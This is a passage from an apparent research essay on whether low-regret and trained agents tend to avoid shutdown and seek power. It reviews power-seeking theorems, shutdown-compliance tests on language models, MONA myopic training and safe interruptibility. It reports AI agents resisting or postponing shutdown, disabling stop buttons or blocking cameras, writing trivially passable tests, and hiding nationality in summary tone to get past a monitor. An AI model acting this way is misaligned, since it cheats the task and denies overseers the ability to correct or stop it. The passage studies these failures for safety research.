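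Some positions can't be ranked by power without more information about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this by comparing a position where the agent can prevent one outcome with a position where it can promote one. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

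| Agent's utilities | Can eliminate one outcome | Can promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to promote the one good outcome. No measure of power can predict both choices unless it accounts for the agents' utilities. So in the regret argument, we can't always tell which comparator earns more by identifying the policy with more power.

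Tarsney thinks this limitation matters less for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. No position is worth more than absolute power to an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is worth almost as much. Such an agent will want near-absolute power unless the attempt would set back its goals a great deal or its prospects are already very good. If future AI systems have to compete with many strong rivals, seeking power will usually be risky and will close off other options. Their final goals would then predict their behaviour better than the general usefulness of power would.

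## Whether the theorems reach nearly optimal and trained agents

The power-seeking theorems count the reward functions for which an exactly optimal policy would avoid shutdown. A learner with low regret is only nearly optimal, and how close it gets depends on how long it has run. If each episode's reward lies between 0 and 1 and regret over K episodes is at most 3√K, the learner can fall short of the best policy by an average of up to 0.1 per episode after 900 episodes, and up to 0.01 after 90,000. A trained agent raises a further problem, because the goal it learned may differ from the reward its designers used.

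### What a small shortfall allows

Suppose an agent chooses one of 100 states at the start of each long episode and stays there until the episode ends. One of these states is shutdown. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent's score for the episode is its average reward per step. Shutdown is the best choice for 1% of reward functions.

Now suppose the agent accepts any choice whose score is within ε of the best. Let x be the reward for shutdown and n the number of other states. Shutdown is acceptable if none of the other n rewards exceeds x + ε. The chance of this is (x + ε)ⁿ if x is below 1 − ε, and 1 otherwise. Averaging over x gives

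probability that shutdown is within ε of the best = 1/(n + 1) + ε − εⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

With n = 99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 11%. A similar calculation shows that shutdown beats every other state by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). The two formulas divide the reward functions into three groups.

| Allowed shortfall ε | Agent must avoid shutdown | Agent may do either | Agent must shut down |
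|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 11% | Under 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 51% | Practically 0% |

Adding more states doesn't remove this freedom. With 999 working states, shutdown is best for only 0.1% of reward functions, but it is within 0.1 of the best for about 10%. When there are many alternatives, the best one has a reward of nearly 1, so shutdown is good enough whenever its reward is above roughly 1 − ε. The huge majorities that come from counting thousands of long-run possibilities, as in Pac-Man, therefore don't apply to an agent that may fall short of the best by a fixed amount.

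A low-regret learner's average shortfall per episode shrinks over time. If its total regret over K episodes is at most 3√K and there are 99 working states, it could have shut itself down in every episode so far for 11% of reward functions after 900 episodes, 2% after 90,000 and 1.3% after a million. For other reward functions, it can still shut itself down in some episodes. For example, if shutdown scores 0.2 less than the best state, a learner with an average shortfall of 0.1 can choose shutdown in half of its episodes.

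### POWER for agents that fall short

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends some of the theorems to ε-optimal policies, under a stricter definition than the one above. From every state, the policy's expected discounted average reward per step must be within ε of the best attainable. A low-regret learner may not meet this standard, because regret doesn't depend on how the learner would behave in states it never reaches. Conversely, an ε-optimal policy that never improves may lose ε at every step, in which case its regret grows in proportion to time.

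The ordinary definition of POWER assumes that the agent will make the best possible use of its position. Turner and colleagues also define a version for agents that don't. Let pol be a rule that assigns a policy to each reward function R, as a training process might. Then

POWER_pol(s) = (1 − γ) × average over reward functions R of the expected value of V(s′),

where s′ is the state that follows s under pol's policy for R, and V(s′) is the discounted reward that this policy earns from s′ onwards. If pol always picks an optimal policy, this equals ordinary POWER.

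The two measures can differ widely. Suppose an agent stands at a door with a combination lock. It can stay where it is, or enter the right code and settle in any of 99 states behind the door. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, its POWER is about 0.99, because some policy enters the right code. If the agent never finds the code and stays outside, its POWER_pol is 0.5.

Theorem F.295 of the thesis connects POWER to POWER_pol. It applies to any state with two actions a and a′, any discount factor from 0 to 1, any k ≥ 1, and any probability distribution over bounded reward functions. If the expected POWER after a is more than k times the expected POWER after a′, then there is some ε > 0 such that the same inequality holds for POWER_pol for every ε-optimal pol.

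The proof uses the fact that if an agent is within ε of optimal for every reward function, its POWER_pol in a state is at most ε below the state's POWER and never above it. Let δ be the expected POWER after a minus k times the expected POWER after a′. The corresponding difference for POWER_pol is at least δ − ε, so it is positive whenever ε is below δ. In the eight-state example of the previous theorems, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the right room has 2/3. With k = 1, δ is 1/6, so every ε-optimal agent with ε below 1/6 has more POWER_pol in the right room than in shutdown.

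But such an agent need not go right. POWER_pol averages over many reward functions, while the learner has only one. If that one clearly favours shutdown, as in Thorstad's example, a patient, nearly optimal agent shuts itself down. The right room still has more POWER_pol, because the theorem compares the agent's prospects after each action, whichever action it takes.

A companion result, Theorem F.310, comes closer to describing the agent's choice. If γ is strictly between 0 and 1, and a leads to strictly more POWER than a′ and is strictly more likely to be optimal, then for some small enough ε, a also leads to more POWER_pol and is more likely to be ε-optimal. An action is ε-optimal if at least one ε-optimal policy takes it, so both actions can be ε-optimal for the same reward function. In the 100-state example with ε = 0.1, avoiding shutdown is ε-optimal for practically all reward functions,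 and shutdown is ε-optimal for 11%. An agent that breaks near-ties in favour of shutdown will shut down for all of that 11%, while one that breaks them the other way will shut down for almost none of it. The thesis acknowledges that tie-breaking rules can make power-seeking less likely in this way.

The theorem has no content when ε is large enough, because if all rewards lie between b and c, every policy is ε-optimal for ε = c − b. The thesis concedes that ε may have to be extremely small, so that "these results do not seem very practically interesting", and then gives a different argument that does not assume near-optimality.

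### Decision rules that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with retargetability. In their simplest example, a game of Pac-Man ends when a ghost kills Pac-Man, or when he reaches a cherry or an apple. If the agent's utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, a maximiser lets the ghost catch Pac-Man. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry sends him to the cherry, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple sends him to the apple. Two different swaps therefore retarget the maximiser from the ghost to the fruit.

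A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. The rule is n-retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there are n permutations that each turn any parameter favouring A into one favouring B. Each permuted parameter must be a valid input to the rule, and two different permutations must never produce the same parameter, even when applied to different parameters. It follows that in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

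The proof is a counting argument. If two members of an orbit favour the ghost, each yields two members that favour fruit, and all four are different. More generally, m members that favour A each yield n members that favour B, and all nm are different. This proves the larger majorities that Turner and colleagues had left to future work. For an optimal agent with 99 working states and one shutdown state, at least 99 members of each orbit favour working for every one that favours shutdown.

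Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule that selects options only by their expected utilities has this tendency, if the larger set of options contains enough copies of the smaller. Such rules include maximising expected utility, minimising it, taking the best of a few options drawn at random, and "satisficing", which means choosing at random among the options above some threshold.

This breadth also shows that the count has little to do with pursuing power. A rule of this kind distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities. If it always chooses one of the three endings, it must end with the ghost exactly a third of the time on average over the six permutations, as an agent choosing at random would. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts the ghost in four of the six permutations and chooses it half the time in those four. It satisfies the theorem because it never favours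 the ghost over the fruit, yet on average it dies as often as the maximiser.

The result also depends on whether the parameter is attached to outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli point out that picking a destination at random and driving there is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four of them lead to death. A rule that can be redirected among final outcomes will tend to survive, because survival gives access to far more outcomes. If the rule can be redirected only among the five actions, it will tend to choose one of the four that lead to death.

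### When learning makes an agent retargetable

A learner must discover which outcomes are rewarded before a change of reward can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli analyse a bandit problem with five actions and fixed rewards. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward but sometimes explores one of the other four. It updates fast enough to learn an action's exact reward from a single try. After 100 trials, training produces a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. They conclude that training is 4-retargetable from the first action to the other four. This means that in every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions make the trained policy favour the other four actions as make it favour the first.

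The proof relies on the learner almost certainly finding the best action. If the learner explores in a fraction e of trials, its chance of finding that action is at least 1 − (1 − e/4)¹⁰⁰. This bound is 92% when e is 10% but only 22% when e is 1%, and with so little exploration the conclusion can fail. For example, if the learner starts with a high estimate for the first action and very low estimates for the rest, then at 1% exploration it never tries a given alternative in 78% of training runs, and never tries either of two given alternatives in 61%. The trained policy therefore probably sticks with the first action even if two others are better. With five different rewards, at most two actions are better than the first in 72 of the 120 permutations, so the policy favours the first action in those 72.

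The same dependence on exploration appears in the full game. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards in other rooms can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms can find a sword as well as a key. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable and therefore more inclined to seek power.

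Low regret establishes part of what this speculation requires. Suppose a learner chooses one outcome per episode and has low regret for every permutation of its rewards. If the best outcome is worth g more than the next best, the learner chooses another outcome in at most a fraction of episodes equal to its regret per episode divided by g. It therefore chooses the best outcome more than half the time once regret per episode is below g/2. Swapping two rewards then swaps the outcomes it favours, as it would for a maximiser. With n alternatives to shutdown, the number of permutations for which the learner mostly avoids shutdown is at least n times the number for which it mostly chooses shutdown.

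How long this takes depends on g. For finite training time in general, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a sequence of decision rules converges to one that has the tendency, then under "rather mild conditions" the rules in the sequence also have it from some point on. They don't prove the conjecture, but they would like to apply it to value iteration, which computes an optimal policy by repeated improvement.

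Some condition is needed because even a learner with very low regret may have no single training time after which the tendency holds for all reward functions. Suppose an agent knows its rewards but, in episode t, shuts itself down unless another outcome is better by more than 1/t. Its regret over a million episodes is at most about 15, and for any reward function without ties it eventually settles on the best outcome. But if all the rewards lie within 0.001 of one another, it shuts itself down in each of the first 1,000 episodes under every permutation. However long the agent runs, there are orbits with rewards so close together that it is still shutting itself down under every permutation.

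### Goals that training leaves open

Thorstad's objection that permuted rewards don't motivate the agent also applies to retargetability. The objection is weaker if training could easily have given the agent one of the permuted goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) develop this idea in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that this function may differ from the one its designers used. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent's action was optimal for that goal in every state it visited during training.

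They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both training-compatible. In earlier experiments by other researchers, agents trained this way ignored the coin and went to the end when the coin was placed elsewhere.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a state it has never seen, where one action leads to permanent shutdown. They assume that

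- the agent's goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative;
- the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training;
- the agent is patient enough that returning repeatedly to at least one reachable state is worth more than a single visit to it.

If n reachable states satisfy the last condition, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, or 99% when there are 99 such states. The proof takes a goal for which shutdown is optimal and swaps the rewards for shutdown and one of the n states. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the agent's past behaviour equally well, but it makes the agent stay on. As the agent becomes more patient, more states can qualify and the guaranteed share rises.

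The model itself favours staying on, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but collects a working state's reward on every visit. In the theorems of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, the agent keeps collecting the shutdown reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there is a single working state, where the agent can stay forever. Staying is then worth ten times that state's reward. If both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is better only 5% of the time, below the theorem's limit of one half. If they range from −1 to 1 instead, shutdown is better half the time, because the working state's reward can be negative.

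The agent's possible goals all led to the same actions in training, and therefore to the same reward, so regret in training can't be used to distinguish them. A learner with zero regret throughout training could either avoid shutdown or allow it in the new state. The prediction that it will avoid shutdown comes entirely from the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Training might instead favour simple goals, or goals that assign shutdown about the same value as the designers would. Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

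If learning continues after training, low regret may even force the agent to accept shutdown. Suppose the designers' reward function gives 1 for accepting shutdown and 0 for avoiding it, and the choice comes up once per episode. A low-regret learner must then come to accept shutdown in nearly every episode, whatever goal it brought from training. If the choice comes up only once, a regret bound can't rule out that the agent avoids shutdown, because the loss from doing so is too small.

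### When willingness to shut down carries over

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask the reverse question in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, a later paper with an author in common. They start with an agent that does shut down and ask whether it will still do so in a slightly different environment. They designate some states as safe, meaning that the agent has shut down or taken some other irreversible step and can never leave.

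Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". Similarity is measured by a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states with similar probabilities.

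The starting assumption can hold, for example, when an agent loses 1 unit of reward for each step before shutdown and nothing afterwards. Every extra step increases its shortfall by 1, so a policy within 0.5 of optimal delays shutdown by at most half a step on average. A learner with regret of at most 300 over 10,000 episodes can delay shutdown by at most 300 steps in total, so low regret here produces the opposite of power-seeking. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that shuts down this readily is of little use, but their theorem also covers agents that do some work first.

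An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can add such a state. If the false shutdown gives the same reward as the real one, the agent loses no reward by choosing it, so it can be nearly optimal or have low regret and still never shut down.

Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for systems such as language models that doesn't assume near-optimality or refer to a reward function. It assumes that the system's response is a fixed function of its input and changes only gradually as the input changes. Under further conditions, the probability that the system shuts down can fall only at a limited rate as the environment changes, so careful testing on similar inputs can limit the risk when the system is used.

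These results don't contradict Krakovna and Kramar's, which leave the agent's goal in the new states open and assume that no old states are reachable. Gunter and colleagues consider small changes and, for near-optimal agents, a reward function that one can compute. Their starting assumption would rarely hold for randomly chosen reward functions. In the 100-state example, shutdown is best by more than 0.01 for only about 0.4% of them. Designers can deliberately choose a reward function that meets the assumption, but the agent must then be nearly optimal for it. Gunter and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely for real-world goals and more plausible in limited settings such as chess.

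### Shutdown tests on language models

Several groups, including Schlatter and colleagues (2026), have tested how language models respond to shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents partway through a task, added a request to stop, and observed what seven language models did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). They tested each model with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

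Each request carried a digital signature, and the model could ask to have it checked before deciding. It could then stop, postpone or refuse. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

They also ran tests without any signature or way of checking. In another set, they placed unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, so stopping was the wrong response.

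| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Wrongly stopped, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
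| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some non-compliant responses are consistent with models resisting shutdown to finish their work. On SWE-chat, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses put the task first, and 61% came after the model had learned that the signature was genuine. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

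Much of the other evidence points to suspicion or confusion. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not complying was that the request looked suspicious (39% of non-compliant responses). Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests there but no signed ones, and it was among the hardest to stop with an unauthorised request. The signed and unsigned results aren't exactly comparable, because the unsigned tests used only one position per task and omitted the reminder that checking was possible. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Kimi read one warning about its token budget, which included an instruction to stop, as a reason to hurry.

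The timing of non-compliance doesn't settle the matter either. On SWE-bench, the non-compliance rate rose from 0.3% early in the record to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models replied that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it described fewer requests as suspicious. We also can't rely on the models' explanations. Over half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. A separate AI model sorted the explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these categories don't establish a model's underlying motivation.

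The behaviour is also much milder than in the theoretical examples, where an agent acts in advance to make shutdown impossible. Most non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks gave the next command for the task, which the test did not run.

Biyani and colleagues measured compliance but not regret, so they didn't test whether low regret leads to shutdown avoidance. The same compliance rate can correspond to very different regret, depending on the reward. Suppose a model ignores 3.6% of stop requests, and carrying on always completes the task. If completing the task earns 1 and stopping earns 0, the model's average regret against a policy of always carrying on is 0.964 per request. If obeying earns 1 and carrying on earns 0, its average regret against a policy of always stopping is 0.036 per request.

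Testing the implication would require fixing the reward, calculating how much preventing shutdown gains or loses, and recording the learner's regret and behaviour. The results could show whether trained agents ever reach a regret low enough, compared with the gap, for the bound of regret divided by the gap to restrict what they do. They couldn't refute the bound itself, which is a theorem.

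## What follows when the comparator class is restricted

Low regret means only that a learner does nearly as well as the best policy in its comparator class. Much of online learning theory uses small classes, such as the policies that repeat a single action forever. A policy of that kind cannot build a machine first and then work with it. A critic might therefore reject premise 1, that the class contains a policy that acquires resources, for many of the guarantees that theorists prove. If no policy in the class acquires resources, a learner can match the best of them without acquiring any.

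The critic is right about what a regret bound against a small policy class requires. But some guarantees use far larger classes, and a learner that meets a bound against a small class can still acquire resources.

### From one repeated action to every sequence

The largest class contains every sequence of actions the agent could take. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) calls policy regret against this class "complete policy regret" and notes that it is equivalent to the usual standard in reinforcement learning. The critic's point therefore applies to many bandit guarantees but not to reinforcement learning guarantees that compare the learner with an optimal policy.

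One of their examples, retold here with fields, shows how much the choice can matter. In each round, a farmer harvests one of two fields. A field yields 1 unit unless the farmer also harvested it in the previous round, in which case it yields nothing. A farmer who always harvests the same field gets 1 unit in the first round and nothing afterwards. Both constant comparators do equally badly, so the farmer has zero policy regret against them. Alternating between the fields would have earned T units over T rounds, so complete policy regret is T − 1. (Malik and colleagues state that external regret against constant actions is also zero. By their own formula it is T − 1, because it credits the other comparator with a field that the farmer has left to rest.)

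No learner can keep complete policy regret low in every environment, even when the learner's actions have no lasting effects. Suppose a fair coin decides in each of T rounds which of two options pays 1 and which pays 0. Every learner earns T/2 on average, but some sequence of choices matches every toss and earns T, so expected regret is T/2.

Malik and colleagues therefore study more regular environments. In a tallying bandit, an action's average reward depends only on how often the agent has taken that action in the last m rounds. The two fields are an example with m = 2. For K actions, their algorithm has complete policy regret of order mK√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that, for two actions, m = 2 and 99% confidence, the bound becomes informative only after about six billion rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(mKT),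 so worst-case regret is proportional to T if effects last for the whole run.

Permanent effects are less of a problem if they always help. In an improving bandit, each option's reward rises with use, by smaller and smaller amounts, as a skill improves with practice. Malik and colleagues report that low complete policy regret is attainable there, although the known guarantees may take arbitrarily long to become useful and require rewards without noise. To achieve low regret in this setting, the learner has to practise an option that gives little reward at first if it would give clearly more per round over a long run.

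### The price of a richer class

A richer class is more likely to contain an acquiring policy, but it makes low regret harder to attain. Hedge is a standard algorithm for full feedback, in which the learner sees after each round what every comparator would have lost. It gives each comparator a weight, reduces the weights of those that lose most, and picks one to follow at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With N comparators and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge has external regret of at most √(T ln N / 2) over T rounds.

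The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so it can stay low even for enormous classes. The table assumes ten actions and a million rounds.

| Comparator class | Number of comparators | Regret bound per round | Contains "build for two steps, then work"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action forever | 10 | 0.1% | No |
| At most one switch between actions | About 90 million | 0.3% | Yes |
| A block of 1,000 actions, repeated | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3.4% | Nearly (it builds again in every block) |
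| Every mapping from 1,000 states to actions | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3.4% | Yes, if the state records the number of machines |
| Every sequence of actions | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 107% | Yes |

The bound for all sequences is uninformative, because no learner can lose more than 100% per round. With two actions instead of ten, the bound would be 59%, not far above the 50% loss that is unavoidable because of the coin. Sequences that repeat a block of actions are a useful compromise. Malik and colleagues prove that in any tallying bandit, some sequence that repeats a block of √T actions is nearly optimal.

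These bounds all apply to external regret, so they support an argument about acquisition only where external regret agrees with policy regret, for instance when the comparators are whole-episode policies and the environment resets between episodes.

In that setting, suppose Hedge runs for a million of the ten-step machine episodes, where the gap is 0.375 once rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With only these two policies in the class, its regret is at most 589, so on average it fails to build in at most 0.16% of episodes. With 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies in the class, that limit rises to 9%. The richer class makes premise 1 safer, but the guarantee then constrains the learner's behaviour less tightly.

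### A floor on reward but no ceiling on behaviour

Suppose the class contains only "work at once". A learner that builds the second machine in every episode earns 16 while its comparator earns 10, so its regret is −6 per episode, or −60,000 over 10,000 episodes. This satisfies any nonnegative upper bound on regret. The bound guarantees a minimum reward, and a learner can exceed that minimum by acquiring resources that no comparator has.

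Some algorithms can't build unless one of their comparators does. Hedge, for example, always follows one of its comparators. But this limit comes from the policies the algorithm can choose, not from its regret bound. A learner that can choose from more policies could have the same bound and build every time.

If policy regret is clearly negative, the learner must be doing something that none of its comparators does. But zero regret doesn't show that the learner is behaving like one of them. For example, a learner that builds the second machine, works for five steps and idles for three earns 10, the same as "work at once", so its regret is zero.

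A designer who wants to rule out acquisition therefore has to restrict the learner itself. In the machine example, this reduces the learner's maximum reward from 16 to 10, a loss of 37.5%. Its regret against a class that includes building then grows by 6 in every episode, though the designer can still prove low regret against the smaller class.

### Short horizons

One restriction is to make the learner ignore rewards beyond a certain number of steps. This has the same effect as shortening the episode, so a learner that counts only the next three steps doesn't build the second machine, while one that counts five does. A short horizon rules out only investments whose gains come too late to count. If the new machine did the work of three machines, building would earn 4 within three steps and working would earn 3, so even the three-step learner would build.

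A fully myopic learner considers only the reward from the current step. In an environment without chance events, zero external regret against all action sequences requires exactly this, because each action must be the best one for the current round. This makes external regret a poor standard for a learner that should invest, but it can be useful to a designer who wants to prevent investment.

Complete myopia would make an agent useless for most long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine it with advice about the future. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

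immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. In the machine example, each step of work earns 1 and each step of building earns 0. If the overseer adds 1.5 for each step of building, the agent builds. If the overseer adds 0.5, it works. The agent can still acquire resources, but only when the overseer sees enough value in doing so.

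Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted plan whose steps earn it only in combination. They prove that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under their method, the agent has an incentive to control only its current state, reward and approval.

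Their experiment closest to shutdown avoidance is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and it can push in two. The agent earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps, so blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes earns at least 1.5, while the intended plan earns less than 1. Because of this gap, low regret over the full episode would require the agent to block the camera nearly every time. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, and a myopic agent with approval did not.

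In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the original team's published data for a neural-network version. Ordinary training ended with the unwanted plan in 91.5% of cases and the intended plan in 7.7%. Myopic training with exact approval ended with the unwanted plan in 0% of cases and the intended plan in 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward first for correct tests and then for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that poor programs passed. Myopic training led to lower measured reward but better programs, as judged by separate tests the model never saw.

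In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of it. With myopic training, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

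These results rely on approval that doesn't depend on what the agent's action actually causes. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen copy of the model achieved using the agent's summary, and the agent again learned to convey nationality. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) makes a related point about goals that immediately reward an agent for the full long-term value of each action. Such an agent is myopic, but it still preserves its goal wherever a far-sighted agent would, because it is rewarded immediately for doing so. In the machine example, if approval equalled all the future reward that building brings, the myopic agent would build exactly when a far-sighted one would.

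Approval from an imperfect overseer may also be too weak to teach the task. Heath replaced exact approval with predictions from a trained classifier. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have had too little training. The lack of reward hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not be able to carry out the unwanted plan either.

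Even with good approval, the method can't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could cheat in one step by writing a program that stored the expected answers. An agent that could empty a company's bank account with one command wouldn't need a long plan to get the money. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, and it might pursue a longer plan for reasons other than the training reward, such as a character its developers had tried to give it.

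The method also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, the researchers did not recommend the method for the AI systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

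### Ignoring interruptions

Another restriction changes how the learner evaluates policies, but not its horizon, so that avoiding an interruption brings no advantage. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the incentive to avoid interruption with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator stops the robot if it is outside and brings it in. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, although its designers consider carrying more important.

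Suppose sorting earns 0.6 per episode and carrying earns 1, or 0 if the operator stops the robot. The robot can also disable the stop button, which reduces its reward by 0.2.

| Policy | Average reward with interruptions | Reward if there were no interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Carry boxes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Disable the button, then carry boxes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

By the ordinary standard, disabling the button is best by 0.2 per episode, so low regret requires the robot to disable it in nearly every episode. If we score policies as though interruptions never occurred, carrying is best and disabling the button lowers the score by 0.2 per episode. A learner with regret of at most 300 by this standard disables the button in at most 1,500 of 10,000 episodes, and this maximum share shrinks as regret per episode falls.

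Orseau and Armstrong define an agent as safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. For example, when an operator presses a button to interrupt a robot, the robot performs the action "stop", and the learning algorithm records this as the robot's action.

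What the robot then learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the robot did something else, while Sarsa uses the one the robot actually performed. Q-learning therefore assigns going outside a value of 1, because carrying is the best action there. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, the average of carrying and stopping, and assigns disabling the button 0.8.

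Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update its estimates using a next action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy instead of the action that the interruption imposed.

The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action, which it couldn't do if it obeyed every interruption from the beginning. It therefore ignores some commands to stop, though fewer over time. In one schedule that satisfies the theorem, it obeys with probability 1 − 1/ln t at step t, which is 86% at step 1,000 and 93% at step 1,000,000, though other constants allow it to obey more often. The proofs also assume that the robot can reach every state from every other, so they don't cover permanent shutdown. For environments with irreversible changes, Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result about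 an idealised agent that no computer could run, judged by the rewards it can still obtain from its present position.

A safely interruptible learner can have high regret by the ordinary standard. In the example, Q-learning earns 0.5 per episode while the policy that disables the button earns 0.8, so Q-learning's ordinary regret grows by 0.3 per episode. Restricting the comparator class therefore doesn't refute the argument from low regret to acquisition, because the learner doesn't satisfy premise 3.

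Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to other ways people or accidents might change an agent's actions. They show that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its estimates use the actions the agent chose or the ones it carried out. Researchers had suggested that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it can learn about one policy while following another. That explanation fails because the corrected version of Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it learns about its own current policy.

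Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether algorithms that search directly for policies could easily be made safe in this way. Langlois and Everitt show that maximising total observed reward, as evolution strategies do by trying out many policies, gives an agent an incentive to avoid interruptions. It can do this by steering towards situations with less oversight, or by making its policy look harmless to an overseer inspecting it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises this result by saying that such algorithms try to obscure the policy and disable the off-switch. Farquhar and colleagues used policy gradients, which also adjust the policy directly, in their language-model experiments, so we can't assume that Q-learning's safety carries over to agents like these.

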